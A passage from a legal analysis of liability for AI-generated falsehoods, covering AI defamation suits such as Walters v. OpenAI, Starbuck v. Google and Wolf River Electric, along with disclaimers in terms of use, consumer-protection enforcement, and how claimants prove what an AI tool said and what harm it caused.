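A claimant must prove that people were at fault, even when software wrote the statement. Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* that actual malice would have to be Google's rather than the AI's. The claimant must prove what the individuals responsible for the publication knew or suspected, not just what the company as a whole knew.

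That requirement comes from *Sullivan*. The New York Times had printed a civil-rights advertisement with factual errors, which its staff could have found by checking earlier articles in the newspaper's files. The Supreme Court held that having those articles on file did not show that the people responsible for the advertisement knew about the errors. By the same reasoning, a public figure cannot prove actual malice merely by showing that Google's software had retrieved a page that contradicted the summary. The same page helps a private claimant much more, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have checked.

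### Why OpenAI won the *Walters* case

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters sued OpenAI, although Riehl had doubted the answer, confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false and never published it.

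Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence but before trial. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists the meaning of the output, fault and damages as three independent grounds for the ruling.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts. OpenAI had warned Riehl repeatedly about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, recounts that when he asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT also gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, well before the lawsuit began. Riehl had not believed the accusation.

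Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. As a public figure on this subject, he also had to prove actual malice, and he could not because he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

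Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman thinks such a weak case offers only limited lessons. He points out that if OpenAI's warnings were enough on their own, suits like this would be pointless. He also doubts that industry standards are a useful measure of care, because a company as large as OpenAI practically sets them.

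The roofing firm would have better evidence than Walters had on every ground. Its customers were looking for a tradesman, had no inside knowledge of the supposed lawsuit and cancelled because they believed the summary. To avoid failing on negligence as Walters did, the firm should bring an expert to explain a specific precaution, such as software that checks whether the cited article names the firm. The expert would also have to show that a reasonable search company would have taken that precaution.

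### Robby Starbuck's claims against Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI tools. As Judge Meghan Adams (2026) sets out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, he alleges that between 14 August and 17 October 2025 the tools generated claims that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg, and had been accused of raping a minor and of stalking an ex-wife who does not exist. He also alleges that the tools invented sources. Google does not argue that any of the 22 outputs is true.

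In December 2023 Starbuck posted on X about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He posted again that month. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent written notices that reached Google's legal department. The earliest output in his claim came two days after the last notice, so he is not suing over what Bard wrote in 2023.

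Google asked for dismissal, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge considers only whether the claimant could possibly succeed if his allegations are true. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, describes this Delaware standard as unusually permissive.

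#### Who had read the outputs

Google objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He pointed to his children, his colleagues and two strangers. One stranger, a woman, asked him about assault allegations that a member of her mothers' group had found through Google's AI. The other believed, based on Google's AI, that he had joined the 2021 Capitol riot. He also cited the AI's answer that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him.

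Google pointed out that Starbuck called the AI unreliable but relied on its figure. Adams accepted the figure for now because the AI might have tracked its users and counted them correctly. Volokh calls such chatbot "admissions" red herrings and does not think they are evidence. His view is more convincing, since a language model can generate a precise number without access to usage records. Starbuck will need real readers to testify, and his lawyer conceded that finding the two strangers could be difficult.

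Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams answered that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. She added that Cason had decided *Walters* on evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, but nobody had yet shown which warnings appeared to readers of the claims about Starbuck.

#### What Google's staff knew

For the motion, both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. Google argued that its warnings ruled out actual malice, that he had not disclosed what his 2025 notices contained, and that the notices had gone to its lawyers instead of the engineers responsible for the AI.

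Adams thought it possible that the notices listed the same accusations, that they reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She would not assume that this group excluded Google's lawyers, because running such a tool is a team effort. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove all three points. Since all 22 outputs came after the notices, he will also have to show that Google had already learned of the same false claims from earlier outputs.

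The judge also gave weight, for now, to another supposed admission by the AI, that Google deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. The same objection applies to this as to the user count. The notices are the stronger part of the plaintiff's case, because Google's internal records can show who read them and what those people did next.

#### The question Google did not contest

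On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of harm. Adams found that emotional distress meets that requirement, and that Starbuck had described specific fears that he or his family would be attacked.

The ruling does not establish that an AI company can be liable for defamation. Google assumed for its motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable. Section 230 was not among Google's three arguments. Haynes Boone notes that OpenAI also failed to get the *Walters* case dismissed at this stage. OpenAI won on the evidence a year and a half later. Google says that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the accusations (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck will lose if the evidence supports Google on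 that and no real reader saw the outputs.

### A life sentence attributed to the wrong man

In September 2026 a federal judge in Chicago also let a claim over AI Overviews proceed, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). The claimant, James Keene, worked undercover for the FBI while in prison, and his story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that overviews in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He also alleges that they cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, although its article did not say he was serving one. The software may have confused him with Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer he befriended for the FBI, who is serving life.

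Google argued that overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and cited its warning about mistakes. Judge Thomas Durkin treated whether the warning had appeared as a disputed fact. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. He says he complained to Google several times from May 2025 and received a private apology for an "unknown error", yet in June 2026 an overview again stated that he had been sentenced to life in prison.

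Keene amended his complaint on 14 October 2026, and its claims remain allegations. If he can prove the apology, he will have evidence that someone at Google accepted that the statement was wrong. Starbuck still has to look for such evidence in Google's records. Keene would still have to connect whoever accepted the error to those responsible for the later overviews.

### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

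The American suit closest to the false-accusation example is *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), brought by a Minnesota solar installer that does business as Wolf River Electric. In September 2024, employees discovered that an AI Overview described the company as being sued by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

The attorney general had sued solar companies in 2022 and solar lenders in 2024, but had never sued Wolf River. The overview cited four pages. According to the complaint, none of them reported a suit against Wolf River, and two did not mention the company. Other overviews gave different dates for the supposed lawsuit, and one suggested that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" when people typed the company's name. In at least one overview,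 readers had to click "Show more" to see a note that generative AI is experimental.

Wolf River's complaint identifies four customers who left in March 2025 alone, with contracts or proposals worth about $390,000 in total. One cancelled a $150,000 order even after the chief executive assured him that the accusation was false. Another sent a sales representative a screenshot of the overview, which is good evidence of publication.

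The company's total claim is far larger. A letter served with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*. The four customers do not prove losses on that scale. Contract prices also overstate the loss, because a company that does not install a solar system saves the cost of the panels and labour.

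Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. Google had received the letter claiming $24.7 million, which showed that the case was large enough for federal court, on 14 March 2025, but did not move the case until 9 June. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Google defamed the company.

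Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because it appears to be a private claimant with tangible losses. The roofing firm shares both advantages. Neither has to prove that anyone at Google knew about the error, but each must show that a careful search company would have prevented it. The long list of mistakes in Wolf River's complaint does not by itself prove this.

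### Why the firm should complain at once

The value of a complaint to the search company as evidence depends on what happens afterwards. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's failure to retract the advertisement was not enough to prove actual malice, because the newspaper had reasonably doubted that the advertisement referred to the official who complained and had asked him to explain. A search company may find it harder to excuse doing nothing, because its system may generate the accusation again and the claimant can sue over the later summary. If the responsible employees knew by then that the accusation was false and could have blocked it, their inaction is much stronger evidence of fault than a refusal to apologise for something already in print.

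The company does not have to believe every complaint, because businesses also object to true reports. The roofing firm should therefore explain the mistake so that an employee can check it in a few minutes. Sending the screenshot, the query and the cited article, and pointing out that the article names a different firm, would prove more than a letter that only calls the summary defamatory.

The firm should also describe the accusation, not just object to one sentence, because the wording will probably change. The date given for Wolf River's supposed lawsuit changed from 2022 to 2024, but the accusation was the same. By contrast, overviews in 2026 allegedly called Keene a drug kingpin, and Google would not learn from a notice about a false life sentence that this was also untrue.

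Complaining does not help the firm prove fault for orders it lost before it complained. Asking for a correction can still affect the size of an award, because some states, including Georgia, whose law applied in *Walters*, restrict punitive damages for claimants who never asked for a correction.

### Liability without fault in England

An English claimant does not have to prove negligence or actual malice. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a humorous article about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones. The newspaper argued that it had invented him, but a real barrister of that name won damages. The House of Lords held that liability did not depend on whether the newspaper intended to refer to the barrister.

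*Newstead v London Express* (1940) is closer to the roofing firm's case. A newspaper correctly reported that a Harold Newstead from Camberwell had committed bigamy, but another Harold Newstead of about the same age lived there. The Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable to him even though its report was true of the other man. The jury had assessed his damages at one farthing, a quarter of an old penny.

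English law also presumes that a defamatory statement is false, so Google would have to prove that a consumer authority had sued the roofing firm. The defence of publication on a matter of public interest requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. A company would struggle to show that it held this belief about a sentence none of its employees had considered.

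The main protection against trivial claims is the serious-harm threshold in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013. A statement is not defamatory unless it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a body that trades for profit, this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove the statement's actual or likely impact and cannot rely only on how damaging the words sound. The roofing firm could meet the test if the cancelled orders were a substantial part of its business, but probably not if one customer had cancelled a small repair.

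Google would also deny that it published the statement. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a training company sued over a search snippet that linked it with the word "scam". Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher, because its software had selected the words automatically from another website and no person at Google had authorised them. No person authorises an AI summary's wording either, so Google could rely on part of that reasoning. But the snippet's words came from someone else's page, whereas an invented accusation comes only from Google's system. The Munich court treated this difference as decisive, and an English judge could do the same.

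The Defamation Act 1996 protects defendants who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to know that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. Parliament meant this defence for businesses such as printers and booksellers. A company whose system writes the accusation and displays it on the company's own page does not fit that group well. Even if the defence applied, it would be much harder to use after the roofing firm complained.

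An English defamation judgment could be difficult to enforce in America. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American free speech standards, unless the claimant would also have won under American law. This matters less for a claim against Google, which has substantial assets in England, than for one against a small foreign provider.

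### Ashley MacIsaac's suit in Canada

Canada's common-law provinces also impose liability without proof of fault, but they mostly lack England's serious-harm threshold. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that a claimant must prove that the words were defamatory, referred to the claimant and reached at least one other person. The court then presumes falsity and damage, and the defendant has to establish a defence.

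The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google under these more favourable rules. Canadian news outlets reported in December 2025 that a First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled his concert after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. The software had apparently confused him with another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised to him. No judgment in his suit appears to have been published by early December 2026.

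Unlike Walters, MacIsaac can identify readers who believed the accusation and an engagement he lost because of it. As a well-known musician, he might have to prove actual malice in the United States, and a mistake that nobody had reported would rarely be enough to prove it. His fame does not raise the standard in Canada.

The harder question is probably whether Google published the words. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory page does not by itself publish its contents. The High Court of Australia reached a similar conclusion about an ordinary search result in *Google v Defteros* (2022). Both cases concerned accusations on someone else's page. If no linked page accused MacIsaac of the offences, Google cannot say it merely helped readers find the accusation.

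The roofing firm could make the same argument in Canada and would not have to find out how Google tests its summaries. A court could find Google liable without proof that the firm lost any orders, though the cancelled orders would affect how much the firm recovered.

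## Terms of use and accuracy warnings

The patient in the dosage example and the taxpayer in the deadline example both used the tools that misled them. The tools' providers will argue that these users accepted terms of use, or at least saw a warning. Terms of use bind a user only as part of a contract, so a provider must prove that a contract existed to enforce them. But a contract can also help the user, who may then sue for breach without establishing a duty of care in tort.

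### Clicking and browsing

American courts ask whether a website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user did something that clearly showed agreement, a test the Ninth Circuit stated in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A user who ticks a box marked "I agree", which lawyers call clickwrap, normally has a contract even without reading the terms. With browsewrap, the site only links to its terms, which say that using the site counts as acceptance.

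Courts often refuse to enforce browsewrap. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York held that people who clicked a button to download a free program had not agreed to its licence, because the link to the licence was further down the page, where they had no reason to look. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link at the foot of every page was not enough by itself, even when it was close to the buttons a customer had to press. Users who know about the terms can be bound by them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company queried a free database daily and received the terms with every result, so it accepted them by continuing to use the database.

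Google (2026) treats anyone who uses its services as having agreed to its American terms, effective 30 July 2026, "whether you're signed in to a Google account or not". A taxpayer who searched without an account and never saw the terms has a good argument that he did not agree to them, but a patient who clicked to accept them when she set up an account on her phone probably did.

Common-law countries also require consideration, but it need not be money. In *Chappell v Nestlé* (1960), customers could get a record by sending in a small sum and three chocolate wrappers. The House of Lords held that the wrappers were part of the consideration, although Nestlé threw them away. Data that a provider can use to develop its models are worth more than discarded wrappers, so an English court could well find that users of a free translation app provide consideration.

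### Paying with personal data in the EU

Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and digital services covers consumer contracts under which the user provides personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. Recital 27 excludes professional services such as translation, which the trader often performs personally, but that description does not fit an automatic translator.

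National law still decides whether there is a contract. Under recital 25, the directive generally does not apply if a company only collects metadata such as browsing history, or only shows advertisements to someone who has no contract with it. The directive therefore probably does not cover the anonymous taxpayer, but it probably covers the patient if she has an account and the provider uses her input to improve its models.

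Where the directive applies, the service must perform as consumers can reasonably expect. A provider can agree on a lower standard only if it specifically tells the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this (article 8(5)). A general warning in the terms of use that the service may make mistakes does not meet that requirement.

The directive leaves compensation to national law. In Germany, sections 327i and 280 of the Civil Code let consumers claim damages, including for purely financial loss, unless the provider shows that it was not at fault. A German taxpayer who asked a chatbot his question through a registered account could therefore have a much stronger claim than the anonymous searcher. He would still have to persuade the court that one wrong deadline made the service worse than consumers can expect.

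### The terms of Google and OpenAI

In its American terms, Google mentions its reputation for "useful, reliable services" but disclaims any warranty of accuracy. It also tells users, "don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial, or other professional advice". Both the disclaimer and this warning are in capital letters.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, apply outside Europe. Users agree to check the output's accuracy before using it, and not to treat it as "a sole source of truth or factual information" or as a replacement for professional advice. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cont ​ain the same accuracy clause but otherwise give users better terms. Google also gives consumers in the European Economic Area (EEA) better terms than it gives Americans.

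| Terms | Commitment on quality | Limit on a free consumer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google, United States | None on accuracy | $200, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Google, EEA (Danish version) | The legal guarantee for digital services | No fixed cap (the €500 cap covers only businesses) |
| OpenAI, outside Europe | None, and use is at the user's "sole risk" | $100, with arbitration for most claims |
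| OpenAI, EEA, Switzerland and UK | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed cap (the $100 cap covers only business use) |

A paid service might not have promised the patient accuracy either. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six AI services from the position of an EU consumer, as the terms stood on 6 November 2025. None gave any assurance of accuracy, and the terms were the same for free and paying customers. All six made users solely responsible for the output.

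In its European terms, OpenAI promises skill and care and accepts responsibility for loss that it causes by breaking the terms. An English taxpayer who had asked ChatGPT for the deadline could therefore sue for breach of contract, and *Caparo*, which is an obstacle to a tort claim for financial loss, would not apply. OpenAI would reply that careful work does not guarantee a correct answer, and that the taxpayer had agreed to check it.

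### Excluding liability

A notice can exclude liability that would otherwise exist, prevent a duty of care from arising, or make it unreasonable to rely on the output. Legislatures have restricted exclusions of liability the most.

Under section 65 of England's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A disclaimer therefore could not defeat the English patient's claim for her kidney damage, whether or not she had a contract. For other losses, a term or notice binds a consumer only if it is fair under section 62, so the taxpayer has no automatic protection. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which now mainly protects businesses, has the same rule on injury and allows other exclusions only if they are reasonable. A hospital that sued the provider of a free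 app for its own losses would have to rely on that reasonableness test.

The EU's 1993 Unfair Terms Directive treats a standard term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury. A Paris court applied the French rules on unfair terms to Twitter in 2018, even though its users paid no money.

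Pandit and colleagues argue that the AI terms of use they read may be unfair under the annex's entry on limiting a consumer's rights after inadequate performance. This argument is plausible for clauses that make the user bear all the risk, but weaker for a plain refusal to guarantee accuracy, because honestly describing a tool as unreliable doesn't take away any right the user already had. They did not examine marketing or on-screen warnings, which a court would also consider.

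German law is stricter than the annex. Section 309 no. 7 of the Civil Code invalidates any standard term that excludes liability for negligent injury to life, body or health. It also invalidates exclusions for gross negligence, whatever the loss.

For product claims, article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* prohibits contracts from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. According to recital 56, such exclusions would defeat the purpose of protecting consumers. A corrigendum of May 2026 closed a one-day gap in the original wording, so the Directive now applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, not after 9 December.

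American courts are more willing to enforce waivers. Google and OpenAI choose California law in their American terms, and California generally enforces a clear release of liability for ordinary negligence, such as one signed at a gym. It does not enforce a release where the service affects the public interest. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release of negligence claims that a hospital had made a patient sign before admitting him, partly because he needed the treatment and could not bargain over the terms. The translation patient could not bargain either, and people who cannot read their medicine labels need help urgently. But she could have asked a pharmacist, and no court seems to have applied *Tunkl* to a free translator.

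She has a stronger answer to the disclaimer if the app counts as a product, because under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid claim for injury to a person. If the American taxpayer agreed to Google's terms, he would probably recover no more than $200 for ordinary negligence, even if he could establish a duty.

### Preventing a duty from arising

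In *Hedley Byrne*, the bank's words "without responsibility" prevented a duty from arising. If a notice could always do that, businesses could avoid the rules on excluding liability by rewording their notices.

The House of Lords considered whether a disclaimer protected a negligent surveyor in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990). The surveyor had valued a modest house for a lender, and the buyer relied on his report although it disclaimed responsibility to her. He had overlooked an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The judges held that he would have owed her a duty of care without the disclaimer, so the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 required the disclaimer to be reasonable. They found it unreasonable because surveyors can insure against such mistakes and few buyers of modest homes can afford a second survey.

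The Consumer Rights Act should lead to a similar result, because it covers notices about a business's obligations as well as its liability. But the facts of the valuation case favoured the buyer much more than the deadline example favours the taxpayer, because she had paid for the valuation and checking it was expensive, while he paid nothing and could have checked the summary with one click. A clear notice that Google accepts no responsibility for legal information might well be fair to him, but a general AI label is not such a notice.

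The patient's position does not depend on this, because the duty she relies on does not require the provider to have accepted responsibility.

### Making reliance unreasonable

A warning is also evidence of what the user knew. For this purpose, whether the user had a real chance to see the warning matters much more than whether there is a contract. Although a contract can bind someone who never opened the terms, a warning cannot have made a user more cautious if he never saw it.

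If the words "check the official deadline" appeared beside the summary, an American court could easily find the taxpayer's reliance unjustified and reject his claim for negligent misrepresentation. An English or German court could do the same, or reduce his damages because he was careless. If the summary carried only a general AI label and the link to the official page, the provider could still make this argument, but it would be weaker.

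A general label should do less damage to the patient's case, since she could not tell from it which words were doubtful. Google's clause on medical advice doesn't fit her case well either, because she already had advice from whoever prescribed the medicine and needed it translated. Google would point to the broader sentence that follows, under which any content on medical topics is for information only. Under section 65(2) of the Consumer Rights Act, she would not be taken to have accepted the risk merely because she knew about a notice that excludes liability.

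If she ignored a warning beside the dose to confirm it with a pharmacist, a court might substantially reduce her award, even in a product liability claim. The kind of warning that gives a provider the most legal protection is therefore also the most likely to prevent the injury.

Courts have not treated a warning as enough on its own to defeat a defamation claim. The Georgia judge in *Walters* relied on OpenAI's warnings together with what the reader already knew, and the Munich court held that an AI label did not release Google from responsibility for a false accusation.

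### People who never accepted the terms

A contract generally binds only those who made it. The roofing firm's customers may have agreed not to rely on an AI summary, but they could not give up the firm's right to sue for defamation. Google's terms also create no rights for outsiders, so the firm cannot sue under them. Similarly, a patient who received a printed translation from a nurse is generally not bound by the translation tool's terms, even if the nurse or the hospital accepted them.

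This is less clear if the injured person has an account. Under OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe, account holders who do not opt out within 30 days must arbitrate most claims "arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services". OpenAI could argue that this clause covers a roofer who uses ChatGPT to write invoices and later learns that someone else got a ChatGPT answer calling him a fraud.

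Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's fatal allergic reaction after a meal at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex. The company said he had agreed to arbitration years earlier when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism, so no judge ruled on it. American courts differ on how far such clauses reach. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to extend a mobile phone customer's arbitration agreement to a television company that joined the same corporate group years later. The roofer has a good argument that his dispute is unrelated to his invoices.

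### Misleading claims about accuracy

A provider that advertises accuracy but disclaims it in the terms of use may break consumer-protection law. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not accept that a disclaimer in small print corrects a misleading headline.

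Authorities have acted against specific claims about AI. The FTC pursued DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", because the company had not tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over its claim that its software, which summarises patients' hospital records, made fewer than one severe error per 100,000. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service.

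The FTC's current inquiry is much broader. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand runs to 50 pages and includes marketing materials, and that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry mainly concerns safety incidents, so it may produce nothing about wrong translations or deadlines.

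In July 2023 the FTC began investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer law by publishing false information through ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the FTC asked OpenAI for every public statement about the products' "capabilities, accuracy, or validity" and for research into what consumers understood about them. Such records could show whether a provider knew that users overlooked its warnings.

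On 1 July 2026 the FTC also proposed a "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy", on which the think tank R Street Institute (2026) submitted comments. The proposal seems to be aimed mainly at deliberate steering of answers, which is a different problem from an accidental change to a dose. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the proposal treats chatbot answers that reflect "ideological objectives" as possible violations. It also warns companies against altering outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

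In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings.

Enforcement of this kind seldom compensates an individual. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for them. State consumer laws often allow private claims, but some exclude free users, such as California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which protects people who buy or lease something. Since 2022, EU law has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair commercial practices access to compensation, so a European taxpayer who chose a tool because of a false accuracy claim might recover his loss.

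Advertising can also strengthen the user's other claims. If a provider promoted its app for reading medicine labels, a patient misled about a dose could cite the advertisement to show that her reliance was reasonable. In a product liability claim, she could also cite it to show that people were entitled to expect correct doses.

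## Proving what the tool said and that it caused the loss

A claim over a wrong translation or AI summary depends on text that may have appeared only once, on one person's screen. If the provider denies that its tool produced the text, the claimant has to prove that it did. If the patient in the dosage example photographs the label again, she may get a different translation, because language models usually choose among likely words partly at random and the provider may have replaced the model since her accident. AI summaries also change with the wording of the query and with the pages the search engine finds.

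Researchers also have difficulty establishing what an AI summary said. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing histories that 900 American adults shared for March 2025. The histories listed their Google searches but not the answers they saw, so Pew ran the searches again in April and warned that an AI summary may change over time. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for laboratory studies that records AI summaries while participants search, but few injured users will have installed a similar tool.

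A provider that cannot reproduce an error has not shown that the error never happened. Suppose an app mistranslates a label once in 100 attempts on average. If engineers test the label 20 times, they have an 82% chance of seeing only correct translations (0.99^20). They would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%, and they would have to test the version of the model that made the error.

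### Records to keep and records to demand

The best evidence is a screenshot or screen recording that shows the date, the query, the whole answer and its links. The patient should also keep the medicine box and her photograph of it, because nobody can show that a translation is wrong without the original. Since screenshots are easy to fake, it helps to have other records that match them, such as a message in which she sent the translation to a relative. A hospital note recording what dose she took and why would be especially useful, because she gave that account before she thought of suing. A chatbot user should save the whole conversation, since the provider may argue that earlier messages caused the mistake.

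The provider may have its own copy. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in the EU to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and British law gives the same right. A query and answer stored under the patient's account should count as personal data. The taxpayer in the deadline example searched without an account, so the search company may say it cannot tell which records are his. An app that translates on the phone itself may leave the provider with no record.

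Anyone considering a claim should ask the provider early, in writing, to preserve its logs. American federal courts require a company to keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and the court in *Forrest* penalized Meta for failing to do so. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers wanted it as evidence in copyright suits.

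American and English claimants can also demand relevant documents from the other side during a lawsuit. German procedure imposes no general duty to disclose them. A German court can order a party to produce a document, but the claimant usually has to identify it, which is difficult without knowing what the provider stores.

### What would have happened without the error

After proving that the translation was wrong, the patient must also prove that it injured her. A doctor must explain whether the extra tablets damaged her kidneys. If she already had kidney disease, the provider will argue that she would have ended up in hospital anyway.

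The court must also decide what would have happened if the provider had not been at fault, which depends on what the provider should have done. If she argues that the app should have translated the label correctly, the court compares her injury with what would have happened if she had taken one tablet every second day. If she argues that the app should have refused to translate the dose, the court must decide what she would have done without a translation. She might have asked a pharmacist, or she might have guessed. Her claim is easier to prove if she had asked pharmacists about earlier prescriptions.

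For a negligence claim, she must also link her injury to the precaution the provider omitted. In England, she must show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Evidence that an automatic check catches half of all dosing errors does not meet that test by itself. But her expert may be able to run her label and the faulty translation through such a check to see whether it flags the error. Few claimants in ordinary negligence cases can test the missing precaution so directly.

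English courts sometimes compensate for a lost chance of financial gain, but the House of Lords confirmed in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) that they do not compensate for a lost chance of avoiding bodily injury. An English taxpayer who overcame the other obstacles would have to show that he would probably have filed in time if he had known the real deadline. If his challenge had a 60% chance of recovering the 20,000 euros, he could receive 12,000 euros.

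German judges must generally be convinced that the error caused the injury, although they have more freedom to estimate the size of the loss. Claimants get more help in proving fault. In a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice held that once a claimant proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. No German court seems to have decided whether this rule covers a free translation app.

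### How often people open the cited pages

A provider will argue that a sensible user would have checked the answer. Pew's figures show that people rarely do. Of the 68,879 searches in its sample, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one. Pew tracked only the first three links in each summary, but missed clicks on later links are unlikely to explain the 1% figure.

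The randomised experiment that found 38% fewer clicks is better evidence that summaries stop people from clicking than the difference between 8% and 15%. Summaries may appear mostly for questions that a short answer can settle, so that difference does not prove an effect. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same two percentages and uses a statistical model to allow for differences between users and queries, but its data are also observational.

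Figures on how often chatbot users click through to sources depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey, conducted by Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. In a survey of 27 markets, only about 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the underlying news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But *Our podcast* (Reuters Institute, 2026) explains that the 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not use chatbots for news. Only 10% had done so in the past week, so the share among people who do must be much higher.

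The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the 4% figure against Google's argument that readers can check its AI Overviews, and concludes that people could check but don't. Pew's 1% figure would support that conclusion better because it comes from observed behaviour on Google's own pages. Pew's finding also makes it hard for a search company to claim it expected readers to verify its answers.

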